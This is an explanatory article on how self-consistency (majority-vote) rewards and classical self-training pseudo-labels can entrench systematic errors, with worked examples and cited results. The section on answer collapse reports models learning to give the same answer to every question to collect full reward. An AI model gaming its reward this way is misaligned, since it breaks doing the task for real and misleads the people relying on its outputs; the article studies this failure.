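# How self-consistency rewards entrench systematic errors in language models

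## What does a self-consistency reward pay for?

A self-consistency reward is a training signal for a language model that needs no answer key. The model writes many solutions to the same question, a short program finds the most common final answer, and training makes the solutions ending in that answer more likely. Researchers use it on questions with one definite final answer, such as a number or a multiple-choice option, because a program can check whether two such answers match without knowing the correct answer. The method is appealing in new or specialised fields, where, as *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, labelled examples and reliable outside checkers may not exist.

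A self-consistency reward is given for matching the model's own most frequent answer and does not depend on the correct answer. Agreement is good evidence of correctness only when the model's mistakes differ from one attempt to the next.

### Voting over sampled answers

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, from a probability for every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives the same solution to a question every time. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so forty runs on one question give solutions that differ to varying degrees. The final answer of each solution is a sampled answer. The majority answer is the most frequent sampled answer, even if fewer than half the samples give it, and an answer's vote share is the fraction of samples that give it.

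Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed majority voting as a way to answer questions without any training. They prompted models to reason step by step, sampled 40 solutions and took the most common answer. On the grade-school word problems of the GSM8K benchmark, this raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model from 56.5% with one greedy solution to 74.4%. They hypothesized that correct solutions reach the same answer however much their reasoning differs, while faulty solutions are less likely to agree with one another. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the idea, describing incorrect reasoning paths as diverse and their errors as random.

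*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a family orders a $10 appetizer and four entrees at $20 each, and tips 20% of the total. Two of three sampled solutions add the tip to the $90 food bill and reach the correct answer, $108. The third leaves out the appetizer and reaches $96, so $108 wins the vote two to one. If a fourth solution had left out the tip and reached $90, $108 would still have led its nearest rival by one vote.

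Voting can help a model that is usually wrong, because wrong answers split their votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if a model solves a question more than half the time, the majority answer over independent samples becomes almost certain to be correct as the number of samples grows. If the model succeeds only 30% of the time, voting can still find the correct answer, provided the wrong answers are diverse. The correct answer must be more probable than each individual wrong answer. At 30%, it wins against seven wrong answers at 10% each but loses to a single wrong answer at 35%. When the model's most likely answer is incorrect, as in the second case, the question has a wrong majority.

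Even with voting, PaLM answered about a quarter of GSM8K wrong and slightly more than half of AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. Voting raised the GSM8K accuracy of UL2, a much weaker model with 20 billion parameters, from 4.1% to 7.3%. Voting selects the answer that a model already gives most often, so it helps little when no answer is clearly the most common or when the most common one is wrong.

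### From vote to reward

Huang and colleagues used the vote to select training data. They sampled 32 solutions per question from PaLM-540B, kept those that ended in the majority answer, and fine-tuned the model (trained it further) to reproduce them. The majority answer serves as a pseudo-label, a label that the model itself produces and that training treats as true. Pseudo-labels were used in machine learning long before this work. With voting at test time both before and after fine-tuning, GSM8K accuracy rose from 74.4% to 82.1%.

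They noted that the majority answer is "not necessarily a correct answer". But on the GSM8K training questions, answers with a larger share of the votes were more often correct, so wrong majority answers tended to have fewer solutions behind them. Each supporting solution becomes training material, so a wrong answer with 10 votes counts for about a third as much as a right one with 30. This is reassuring on average for a benchmark where the vote was mostly right, but a wrong answer with 30 votes still counts as much as a right one with 30.

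In 2025 two groups used majority voting to compute the reward in reinforcement learning, where the model samples solutions, each solution gets a numerical reward, and an update makes the higher-rewarded solutions more likely. For maths, the usual reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known correct answer and 0 otherwise. This is the gold reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) replaces the known answer with the majority answer among the model's samples and calls the method Self-Rewarded Training.

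1. The program draws a small batch of questions, 16 in their experiments, and the current model writes 32 solutions to each.
2. The program extracts the final answers and counts them. Solutions without a readable final answer have no vote, and a question with no readable answers at all drops out of the step.
3. Every solution that matches the majority answer gets reward 1 and every other solution gets 0. This is the majority-vote reward.
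4. An update changes the model's parameters slightly in favour of the solutions with reward 1. The next step starts from the changed model.

Huang and colleagues made their labels in one pass, before fine-tuning began. In the loop, the updated model does the next round of voting, so both gains and errors can compound. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a popular false answer whose vote share grows from round to round, and such an answer can become permanent.

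In *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same reward on the unlabelled test questions themselves. They took a majority vote over 64 solutions to each question and trained on 32 of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter maths model from Alibaba, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a hard American school competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. In another run, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average single-sample accuracy after training was more than 20 points above its majority-vote accuracy before training, so training can raise a model's accuracy above that of its initial majority vote.

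Shafayat and colleagues trained a model with a self-consistency reward on each of two collections of competition problems, then tested it on questions outside the training set. In both cases, its peak accuracy essentially matched what the gold reward achieved. The method can work, but it has trouble with particular questions, which is easiest to see in a single update.

### One update under two rewards

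The update does not use the raw reward. It uses the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline, and the baseline is the average reward over all samples for the same question:

advantage of a sample = its reward − average reward for the question

For each sample, the update then moves the parameters in the direction that raises the probability of that solution, scaled by the advantage, so a negative advantage makes the solution less likely. Subtracting the baseline reduces the random variation of the update without changing its average direction.

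Suppose the model writes 16 solutions to a question whose correct answer is A. Nine answer B, five answer A and two answer C. The average majority-vote reward is 9/16, which is B's vote share, while the average gold reward is 5/16.

| Answer | Samples | Majority-vote reward | Advantage | Gold reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 5 | 0 | −0.56 | 1 | +0.69 |
| B | 9 | 1 | +0.44 | 0 | −0.31 |
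| C | 2 | 0 | −0.56 | 0 | −0.31 |

On the same sixteen solutions, the gold reward and the majority-vote reward push A and B in opposite directions. The gold reward pushes each A solution strongly upwards, while the majority-vote reward pushes it down by the same amount as each C solution. Only the two C solutions receive the correct reward under majority voting, so 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong. The majority-vote advantages sum to about +3.9 for B (9 × 0.4375), −2.8 for A and −1.1 for C. Most of the downward pressure falls on correct solutions, because most of the solutions that disagree with B are correct.

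Five votes for A and two votes for C are different evidence, but the reward treats them the same. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises this as a general objection to the method, because the vote keeps only the most frequent answer and discards the rest of the distribution.

Implementations scale the advantages differently. Shafayat and colleagues use a leave-one-out baseline, which subtracts the average reward of the other fifteen samples from each sample's reward. This multiplies every advantage in the table by 16/15 without changing its sign, so B's samples get +0.47 and the others get −0.60. Zuo and colleagues use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which also rescales the advantages within each question's group of samples without changing their signs.

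### Scattered, systematic and shared errors

Nine votes out of sixteen for B could be bad luck. If the model gives A a slightly higher probability, a second draw of sixteen may well favour A, and the next update would then push the model towards A. If B is the more probable answer, the second draw will probably favour B too. An error is systematic if the model repeats it when sampled again, and scattered if it varies from sample to sample. The case for voting rests on scattered errors.

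Zuo and colleagues found that scattered errors make the reward surprisingly accurate even where the majority answer is wrong, an effect they call a "Lucky Hit". When the pseudo-label is wrong, a sample with a different wrong answer gets 0, as it would under the gold reward. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial pseudo-labels were right for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were right. The base model's most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions, so only a few samples wrongly received a 1. In the example with A, B and C, the same rule got 12.5% of the rewards right because the wrong answers were concentrated on B.

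The 92% somewhat overstates how well the method works, because it counts every reward equally and the update does not. Suppose all sixteen samples for a question are wrong, three agree on D, and the other thirteen each give a different answer. Thirteen of the sixteen majority-vote rewards are then correct. Under the gold reward, every sample gets 0, the baseline is 0, and the question has no effect on the model. Under the majority-vote reward, each D sample gets an advantage of +0.81 and each of the others gets −0.19, so the only answer the update reinforces is a wrong one. One such update has a small effect. If D won by accident, a later vote may favor another answer, but if D is a systematic error, it will tend to win again.

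On a single question, a systematic error looks the same as a correct answer in the vote, because in both cases many samples agree. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the model's own probabilities would not have helped much to tell them apart. When they weighted each PaLM solution by its length-adjusted probability, accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, against 74.4% for the plain count, because the model assigned similar probabilities to correct and incorrect solutions.

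Some systematic errors affect only one question, for instance when an awkward sentence leads most samples to the same misreading. Others are shared errors, which follow one mistaken rule across many questions. For example, a model might usually count 1 as a prime number. Asked how many primes there are below 20, it mostly answers 9 instead of 8. Asked for the sum of the primes below 10, it mostly answers 18 instead of 17. The two answers look unrelated, but the same faulty step produced both, and rewarding either one makes that step more likely. The model uses the same parameters for every question, so updates from a shared error can reinforce one another in a way that updates from unrelated misreadings generally do not.

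### One answer to every question

Majority-vote training can also fail in a way that is easy to confuse with a wrong majority. A model that ignores the question and always gives the same final answer agrees with itself perfectly, so it collects the full reward. Shafayat and colleagues saw this when they trained on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition-style maths problems. Accuracy on other tests peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell, and after 1,200 steps the model wrote a few incoherent tokens followed by the answer 1, whatever the problem. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found the same collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose model, on science questions. By step 846 it was answering 0 and receiving a reward of 1.0, even on a problem about a sucrose solution where its written reasoning had reached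 the correct 68.4 grams. Unlike a wrong majority, which comes from attempts to answer the question and can exist before training starts, the collapse to a single answer appeared only after hundreds of updates.

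## How did earlier self-training entrench its own errors?

Long before anyone applied the idea to language models, researchers trained models on the models' own predictions. They worked mostly on classification, in which a model picks one label from a fixed list for each example, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. They usually had a few labelled examples and a great many unlabelled ones, and semi-supervised learning is the name for learning from both. Self-training is one of its oldest methods:

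1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Run it on the unlabelled examples. For each one, note the most probable label and the probability that the classifier gives it, which is its confidence.
3. Keep the examples whose confidence is above a threshold, such as 0.95, and treat the predicted labels as true.
4. Train again on the labelled examples and the kept ones together, then go back to step 2.

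In 1965 H. J. Scudder analysed a pattern-recognition machine that learns from its own decisions. In 1995 David Yarowsky used this kind of learning to identify word senses, for example to decide whether "plant" in a sentence means a factory or a living thing. His program learned from unannotated English text and chose the right sense more than 96% of the time. It relied on words tending to keep one sense throughout a document and to have one sense beside any particular neighbouring word. These tendencies can help catch some mistakes. If the program has marked nine uses of "plant" in an article as the factory and a tenth as the living thing, the tenth is probably wrong.

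Dong-Hyun Lee applied the method to deep neural networks in 2013, calling the labels it produced pseudo-labels. After a first stage of training, each unlabelled image was labelled with the class the network considered most probable. Images have no rule like one sense per document, so only the other labels in the training set can counteract a wrong pseudo-label.

### One round in numbers

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal. It has trained on 100 labelled photographs, ten of each kind, and now predicts labels for 1,000 unlabelled ones, of which 100 show wolves. At a confidence threshold of 0.95, 400 photographs pass, and 90% of their labels are right. Of the 40 wrong labels, 30 are wolves labelled "dog". The other ten are scattered errors, such as a horse labelled "deer" or a frog labelled "bird".

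The classifier then trains on the 400 photographs and the original 100. The one horse labelled "deer" is among perhaps 35 labelled "horse", so a classifier that learns what horses look like will fit 35 of the 36. But only ten of the 400 photographs are wolves labelled "wolf". Together with the ten labelled wolves from the original set, that makes 20 wolves with the right label, against 30 that the classifier itself has labelled "dog".

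After this training, wolves that used to score 0.8 for "dog" may score more than 0.95 and pass the threshold in the next round. Suppose 600 photographs now pass and 60 are mislabeled, including 55 wolves labeled "dog". The labels are still 90% right overall, so anyone who checks only the average won't notice that the number of mislabeled wolves in the training set has nearly doubled.

### Confirmation bias

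This problem is usually called confirmation bias, after the psychological term for people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, used the term for a related method, consistency training. This method penalises a model when its predictions for two differently distorted copies of an image differ. It needs no label because the model's own predictions serve as targets, but those targets can be wrong. If the penalty for inconsistency outweighs the penalty for misclassifying labelled images, the model stops learning anything new. The original concern was therefore that a model would stop learning, rather than become more confident in a particular mistake.

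Their remedy was a better teacher. They kept a second copy of the network whose parameters θ′ are a running average of the parameters θ of the network in training:

θ′ (new) = α × θ′ (old) + (1 − α) × θ

Mean Teacher trains a network to match the predictions of a teacher whose weights are a running average of the network's own. Each training step contributes 1% to that average early in training and 0.1% later. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with 250 of the 73,257 images labelled, training on the labels alone gave an error rate of 27.77%. Consistency training lowered it to 9.69% without the averaged teacher and 4.35% with it. When all the images had labels, the teacher made no difference. Averaging over steps smooths out mistakes that come and go during training, but it has no obvious way to remove a mistake that the network makes at every step.

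Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, gave "confirmation bias" its now usual meaning of overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels that the network itself predicted. The network becomes more confident in the incorrect predictions and tends to resist new changes. The paper notes that other researchers had described the same thing as noise accumulation.

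Their experiments began with a naive baseline. A 13-layer network first trained for ten epochs (passes through the data) on labelled images alone. It then trained on the unlabelled images as well, using its own predicted class probabilities as soft pseudo-labels and updating them after every epoch. There was no threshold, so every image was used. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, had two extra terms. One pushed the network's average prediction towards an even spread over the classes, and the other pushed each individual prediction towards one class.

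The even-spread term counters a network's tendency, early in training, to put every image in the same class, much as the language models described above came to answer 1 or 0 to everything. In a later version of the method, with 500 labelled images, a weak even-spread term and a strong push towards certainty left the network wrong on 83.96% of validation images, compared with 90% for random guessing among ten classes.

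Arazo and colleagues then made two changes to the baseline. The first was mixup, which blends two images and their labels in the same proportion. A picture that is 70% frog and 30% truck gets a label that is 70% "frog" and 30% "truck". The network therefore seldom trains on a wrong label at full weight, and it becomes less confident overall. The second change was a minimum number of labelled images in each batch of 100. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. If only 500 of them are labelled, a batch contains one labelled image on average, and the other 99 have the network's own guesses as labels. Arazo and colleagues set the minimum at 16. The table gives validation error rates in percent. CIFAR-100 is a similar set with 100 classes.

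| Training | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive pseudo-labels | 52.44 | 11.40 | 48.54 |
| With 16 labelled images per batch | 35.08 | 10.90 | 46.60 |
| With mixup | 32.10 | 7.16 | 41.80 |
| With both | 13.68 | 6.90 | 38.78 |

The naive method is tolerable with 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10 and bad with 500. With 500 labels, it got 52.44% of test images wrong, while a network trained on the labels alone got 43.64% wrong. The comparison is loose because the images differ and the labels-only network had extra data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network). Still, it suggests that adding tens of thousands of self-labelled images made the network less accurate than training on the 500 labels alone.

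Requiring more labelled images per batch sometimes hurt. With 500 labels, a minimum of 64 labelled images per batch raised the error from 13.68% to 19.40%, perhaps because the network trained on the same few images too often. The final method, which also used dropout and colour changes, had test errors of 8.80%, 6.85% and 5.97% with 500, 1,000 and 4,000 labels. Training with mixup on only the labelled images gave 37.60%, 28.59% and 15.94%.

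Arazo and colleagues measured how certain the network was about the images it got wrong, using the cross-entropy between an even spread over the classes and the network's prediction. With ten classes, this is 2.30 when the prediction is also even, and about 6.1 when the network puts 99% on one class and splits the rest evenly. Under naive training, the network failed to correct its mistakes and became much more certain of them as training went on. Mixup reduced this certainty, and the minimum number of labelled images reduced it a little further with 500 labels.

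The remedies were less general than the table suggests. With 500 labels, a different architecture (28 layers, 1.5 million parameters) had an error of 29.50% when trained with mixup and 16 labelled images per batch. Arazo and colleagues attributed this to a stronger confirmation bias, in which the network fitted incorrect pseudo-labels and did not properly learn the labelled images. Light dropout and colour changes reduced the error to 10.94%.

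Errors in self-training seem to become entrenched early. Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, trained a small network to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points, starting from 2, 5, 10 or 20 labelled points per class. The pseudo-labels ended up about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20, but much worse with 2, so the bias jumped rather than growing in proportion to the missing labels. After 25 of the 200 training iterations, the network corrected its wrong pseudo-labels only slightly. Wen and colleagues then mixed in better pseudo-labels, which they got by clustering the points, for five epochs at different stages of training. The earlier they did this, the more it helped. By three-quarters of the way through, the network had already fitted its first guesses.

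### What a confidence threshold lets through

Most self-training methods train only on confident predictions, whereas the naive baseline trained on all of them. The standard example, *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020), takes a pseudo-label from a lightly altered copy of an image and keeps it only if the model's confidence is high. The model then trains to predict that label from a heavily distorted copy of the same image. On CIFAR-10, *FixMatch* reached 94.93% accuracy with 250 labels and 88.61% with 40, or four per class.

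With ŷ for the pseudo-label, z for the confidence and t for the threshold, the loss on one unlabelled image is:

loss = −log p(ŷ) if z ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

Here p(ŷ) is the probability that the model in training gives to the pseudo-label. The formula doesn't include the true label. *Re-distributing Biased Pseudo Labels for Semi-supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2021) points out that the method assumes high confidence goes with good accuracy. That is often true on average, but not for the confident mistakes that matter here.

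Suppose the classifier in the wolf example is wrong on 250 of the 1,000 photographs, and 60 of those are wolves that it labels as dogs. Wolves are then 24% of the mistakes. Most of the others are blurred or awkward pictures on which the classifier gives its top label a probability of 0.4 or 0.6, so the threshold removes them. Of the 40 mistakes that pass, 30 are wolves, or 75%. The threshold has cut the error rate from 25% to 10%, but most of the remaining mistakes are now the same one. Because a classifier tends to be more confident in its systematic errors than in its scattered ones, filtering on confidence mainly removes the scattered errors, which would have done the least harm.

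Training on the distorted copies can then strengthen the mistake. If the classifier already gives "dog" 0.96 on a picture of a wolf, training on the same picture changes little, because the push on the score for "dog" is proportional to the gap between 0.96 and 1. On a distorted copy, the classifier may give "dog" only 0.6. The gap, and so the push, is now ten times as large, and the classifier learns to label that wolf a dog even when the picture is cropped or recoloured.

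Gilhuber, Hvingelby and colleagues (2023), in *How To Overcome Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Image Classification By Active Learning*, demonstrated the problem on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that modern networks find easy. They built a version in which 95% of the images came from a collection rich in ambiguous digits, such as a 4 that looks much like a 9. With up to 200 labelled images, more than 40% of the FixMatch pseudo-labels above the confidence threshold were wrong. The table gives test accuracy on ordinary digits, in percent, when the labelled images were chosen at random. FlexMatch is a later variant of FixMatch that adjusts its thresholds during training.

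| Training | 50 labels | 250 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 48.6 | 82.3 |
| Pseudo-labels with a 0.95 threshold | 39.6 | 75.9 |
| FixMatch | 38.1 | 71.3 |
| FlexMatch | 34.3 | 74.8 |

Every method that used the unlabelled images did worse than training without them. The digits were deliberately difficult and the network was small, so the size of the gap may differ on other data. But a 0.95 threshold did not protect these methods from ambiguous images.

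Self-training can also fall short when its pseudo-labels are accurate. In another version of the data, most examples of each digit were near-copies in one style. A larger share of FixMatch's pseudo-labels above the threshold were correct than on ordinary MNIST, yet accuracy stalled at roughly 82%, well below the result on ordinary MNIST. The model kept training on the same easy examples and saw little of the rest.

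An unrepresentative set of labels can also make the threshold unreliable from the start. *Leveraging Ensemble Diversity for Robust Self-Training* (2023) compared random and biased samples of labelled data. The biased samples led to biased confidence, and performance dropped sharply on every dataset. On some datasets, including one about mushrooms and one about phishing, self-training hurt performance.

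### Errors that gather in one class

Researchers saw self-training entrench errors in programs that build word lists before they saw it in image classifiers. Such a program starts with a few seed words from one category, finds the phrases they occur in, adds other words that occur in the same phrases, and repeats. Suppose the category is flowers and the seeds are "tulip" and "orchid". The program correctly adds "rose", "lily" and "daisy". But these are also women's names, so it picks up phrases such as "her sister" followed by a name, and then adds "Emma" and "Sarah". After that, it adds mostly names.

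In 2007 James Curran, Tara Murphy and Bernhard Scholz called this semantic drift and proposed growing several lists at once, with each word allowed on only one. "Emma" would then go on a list of women's names and stay off the flower list. In the flower example, every early addition was correct and the drift began with words that belong to two categories, so checking the accuracy of the first few rounds would have shown no errors.

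Image classifiers drift towards some classes in a similar way, even when the data is balanced. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* that FixMatch produced highly uneven pseudo-labels on CIFAR-10, although the labelled and unlabelled images were both evenly divided among the ten classes. They attribute this to similarities between classes. When some classes resemble each other, the model gives one class's label to images from the others, and that class becomes what they call a false majority.

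A gain in average accuracy can hide a loss on some classes. *Don't fear the unlabelled* (2022) compared a version of FixMatch with training on the labelled images alone. On CIFAR-10, overall accuracy rose from 87.27% to 93.87%, and accuracy on the worst class rose from 70.08% to 82.25%. On CIFAR-100, overall accuracy rose from 62.62% to 69.28%, but accuracy on the worst class fell from 28% to 23%. The CIFAR-100 figures come from a single split of the data, and the test set has 100 images per class, so the fall amounts to five images and may be chance. Still, the paper offers a plausible explanation, which is that a fixed threshold admits more pseudo-labels from easy classes, so they get more training and hard classes get less.

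Chen, Jiang and colleagues, in *Debiased Self-Training for Semi-Supervised Learning*, trace this bias partly to the problem itself and partly to training on pseudo-labels that may be wrong, which lets errors accumulate from round to round. *Dual Classification Head Self-training Network for Cross-scene Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2025) reports their finding that aggressive training on pseudo-labels enlarges the bias in certain categories, and describes their remedy, which gives the network two output layers with separate parameters. One layer produces the pseudo-labels and the other learns from them, so a wrong pseudo-label does not directly alter the layer that will make the next ones.

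Even very simple classifiers show the effect. *The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers* (2022) analysed a classifier that separates two clouds of points with a flat boundary. When the two classes were equally common, many rounds of self-training did almost as well as training on the true labels. When one class was more common, self-training still found the best direction for the boundary, provided that the first classifier was somewhat informative, but it could put the boundary in the wrong place and so assign some of one class's points to the other. Performance worsened as the imbalance grew.

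Gilhuber and colleagues found the same problem on a version of MNIST in which half of the digits were about a tenth as common as the others. The pseudo-labels that FixMatch selected favored the common digits, and training on them reinforced the imbalance, so the rare digits became even rarer among the pseudo-labels. With 250 randomly chosen labels, FixMatch reached 69.0% accuracy, against 68.9% for training on the labels alone. When the researchers instead chose 250 images to label that covered the data more evenly, FixMatch reached 90.3% and training on the labels alone reached 79.2%. Labels helped far more in the neglected regions, where the model otherwise had only its own guesses to learn from.

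Researchers can also count the accumulated errors when they know the true answers. *Combating Confirmation Bias* (Ding, Yin and colleagues, 2023) studied programs that match entries for the same person or place in a Chinese and an English database of facts. Of 15,000 known matches, the researchers used 30% for training and the rest to check the pseudo-labels. Accepting every pair above a similarity threshold let in many wrong matches from the start, and both correct and wrong matches increased from round to round.

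Ding and colleagues dealt with the wrong matches in two ways. They allowed each entry only one partner, which removed every match that conflicted with another. For wrong matches without a conflict, they trained several models separately and kept only the pairs on which all of them agreed. This reduced these errors but did not eliminate them, because the models could all agree on the same wrong pair.

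### When self-training corrects errors

Self-training often works, and sometimes it produces a classifier much better than the one that made the labels, even though it adds no information about the true labels. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved that this improvement must happen under certain conditions, which also show where self-training can fail.

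In their setting, a first classifier gives every example a pseudo-label. A second classifier is trained both to match the pseudo-labels and to give neighbouring examples the same label. Two images are neighbours if a small change to each, such as a crop or faint noise, can produce the same picture.

The main condition is expansion. Take one class, say wolves. For any set V of wolf pictures, write P(V) for its share of all wolf pictures, and N(V) for the set together with all its neighbours. The class expands by a factor c, for sets up to size a, if

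P(N(V)) ≥ min{c × P(V), 1} for every V with P(V) ≤ a

No small group of wolf pictures is isolated from the rest of the class. Together with its neighbours, any such group makes up at least c times as much of the class as it does alone, or else the whole class.

The theorem needs three things. In every class, the share of examples with a wrong pseudo-label must be below one third. Each class must expand by a factor above 3, for sets up to the size of the largest such share. And the classes must be well apart, so that small changes to an image almost never change what it truly shows. Write μ for the share of examples where they do, and let c now stand for the expansion factor or for 1 divided by the largest wrong share, whichever is smaller. The best second classifier then satisfies:

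its error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × (error of the pseudo-labels) + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

If 10% of the pseudo-labels in each class are wrong and the classes expand by a factor of 6, then c is 6 and the second classifier's error is at most 4% plus 2.4μ. Wei and colleagues show that simple round clouds of points can expand this much, for sets up to 16% of a class. The condition requires c to be greater than 3 because at c = 3 the first fraction equals 1 and the bound guarantees no improvement.

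Neighbours with the right label correct the mistakes. Suppose the second classifier copies all the mistakes, which cover 10% of the wolves. To be consistent, it must also mislabel their neighbours. By expansion, the mistakes and their neighbours make up at least 60% of the wolves, so at least 50% are wolves whose pseudo-label was right. The classifier would have to contradict those labels to agree with the wrong 10%, so it does better to contradict the 10%. This argument fails once few enough mistakes remain. If the classifier copies mistakes on only 2% of the wolves, those wolves and their neighbours may make up just 12%, of which 10% can lie inside the original mistakes. The classifier then contradicts the right pseudo-label on only 2% of the wolves, no more than the share on which it agrees with a wrong one, so correcting the copied mistakes would not improve its overall agreement. That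 leaves up to 2% wrong inside the original mistakes and up to 2% wrong outside them, which is the 4% in the bound.

Errors concentrated in one place undermine this guarantee in two ways. The first is that one class can have a much larger share of wrong labels than the dataset as a whole. Suppose 10% of all pseudo-labels are still wrong, but 30% are wrong in one class. Then c can be at most 3.33, and the bound on the error rises from 4% to about 8.6%, leaving out μ. Once a class's share of wrong labels reaches one third, there is no guarantee. In the earlier example, the classifier labels 60 of the 100 wolves as dogs, which is far beyond that limit.

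The other way needs only a small number of errors. Suppose 10% of the wolves are in snow, and the pseudo-labels are wrong on exactly those wolves. If the neighbours of a snowy wolf are nearly all other snowy wolves, the set of snowy wolves barely expands, and hardly any neighbour has the right label. The second classifier can then call every snowy wolf a dog, matching every pseudo-label while staying almost perfectly consistent. In an appendix, Wei and colleagues give a looser version of their condition, which requires every large enough subset V of the mistakes to have correctly labelled neighbours of the same true class that together outweigh V. Scattered mistakes can meet this condition easily, but the snowy wolves fail it because the weight of such neighbours is close to zero.

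It is hard to check how far real images satisfy the condition, because it concerns all possible images, and those in a training set lie too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues instead used an image generator, which can supply as many pictures as needed, and found correctly classified neighbours for typical misclassified pictures. The theorem also describes only the best classifier for the combined goals. It doesn't cover how training gets there, including the early rounds in which Wen and colleagues saw most of the damage.

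The same problem is harder for language models in at least one respect. The majority-vote reward has no term rewarding consistency between neighbouring questions, so if most samples for a question repeat the same mistake, any correction has to come from training on other questions.

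## Can more samples reveal that the majority is wrong?

The benefit of collecting more samples depends on whether the wrong answer won the vote by chance or because the model is more likely to produce it. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* analyses how the number of samples affects each case, for questions with two possible answers.

### Unlucky draws and wrong majorities

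Suppose a model answers two questions, whether 97 is prime and whether 91 is prime, and 60% of its samples answer yes to each. 97 is prime, but 91 is 7 × 13, so a sample is correct with probability 0.6 on the first question and 0.4 on the second. The analysis uses five quantities for each question:

- ρ (rho) is the probability that one sample is correct.
- m is the number of samples, an odd number so that the vote cannot tie.
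- B is 1 if the model's more probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. It is 0 for 97 and 1 for 91.
- V is the probability that the majority answer among the m samples differs from the model's more probable answer.
- U is the probability that the majority answer is wrong, which means that training uses a wrong label.

They are related by

U = B + (1 − 2B) × V

For 97, B is 0 and U equals V, so the label is wrong only after an unusual draw. For 91, B is 1 and U equals 1 − V, so the label is right only after an unusual draw. Unusual draws become rarer as the number of samples grows:

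V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²)

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent draws is likely to be from its expected value. The bound is the same for both questions because 0.6 and 0.4 are equally far from 0.5.

The exact probabilities come from the binomial distribution. With 15 samples, the label for 97 is correct if at least eight samples are correct. The chance of exactly k correct samples is C(15, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(15−k), where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of 15. Adding this up from k = 8 to k = 15 gives a 0.787 chance that the label is correct.

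| Samples | Chance of a right label for 97 | Chance of a right label for 91 | Upper bound on V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 78.7% | 21.3% | 74.1% |
| 31 | 87.2% | 12.8% | 53.8% |
| 63 | 94.6% | 5.4% | 28.4% |

The column for 97 illustrates Condorcet's jury theorem, the classic argument for majority voting, and the column for 91 shows the theorem in reverse, where more votes make the right answer less likely to win. A label copied from a single sample would be right 40% of the time, but one chosen by a vote of 63 samples would be right only 5.4% of the time.

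The bound is loose. It guarantees that V is below 5% for either question only at 150 samples, but the exact calculation shows that 67 are enough. Near-ties need far more. If a model were right 51% of the time, V would fall below 5% only at about 6,800 samples, so a majority vote over 32 or 64 samples would be close to a coin toss.

As the number of samples per question grows, the share of wrong labels in a training set approaches the share of questions where the majority is wrong, and it cannot fall below that. Suppose 70 questions are like 97 and 30 are like 91. On average, 61.5% of the labels are right with 15 samples, 64.9% with 31 and 67.9% with 63, and the limit is 70%. The average improves even though the labels for the 30 questions like 91 get worse. The paper's bound on the trained model's error includes the share of wrong-majority questions as a separate term, which does not change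 with the number of samples or training examples.

In the paper's test, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model trained on 83 AMC competition problems, using votes of 16, 32 or 64 samples. With larger votes, the labels fluctuated less and accuracy rose more steadily, as expected if V falls. The test did not track the wrong-majority questions separately, so only the mathematics supports the other half of the prediction.

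### Identical votes, different correct answers

Suppose a model says yes about 60% of the time when asked whether 97 is prime, and equally often when asked whether 91 is prime. In 31 samples per question, it says yes 19 times to each. Majority voting rewards yes both times, although 91 is 7 × 13. Any other rule that uses only the counts must also treat the two questions alike. Requiring a two-thirds majority rejects both answers, and rewarding the minority answer is right for 91 but wrong for 97. A thousand samples would measure the 60% more precisely but would not show which majority is wrong.

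In statistics, a quantity is unidentifiable when two different values of it would produce the same data. The paper concludes that B is generally unidentifiable without outside supervision, so it uses the vote share only to judge whether another draw would give the same label. In its run on AIME 2025, the vote shares rose towards 100% while almost every label was wrong.

The same limit applies to a more detailed reward. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* rightly objects that the vote discards most of the counts, but keeping them all would still not show whether 91 or 97 is correct.

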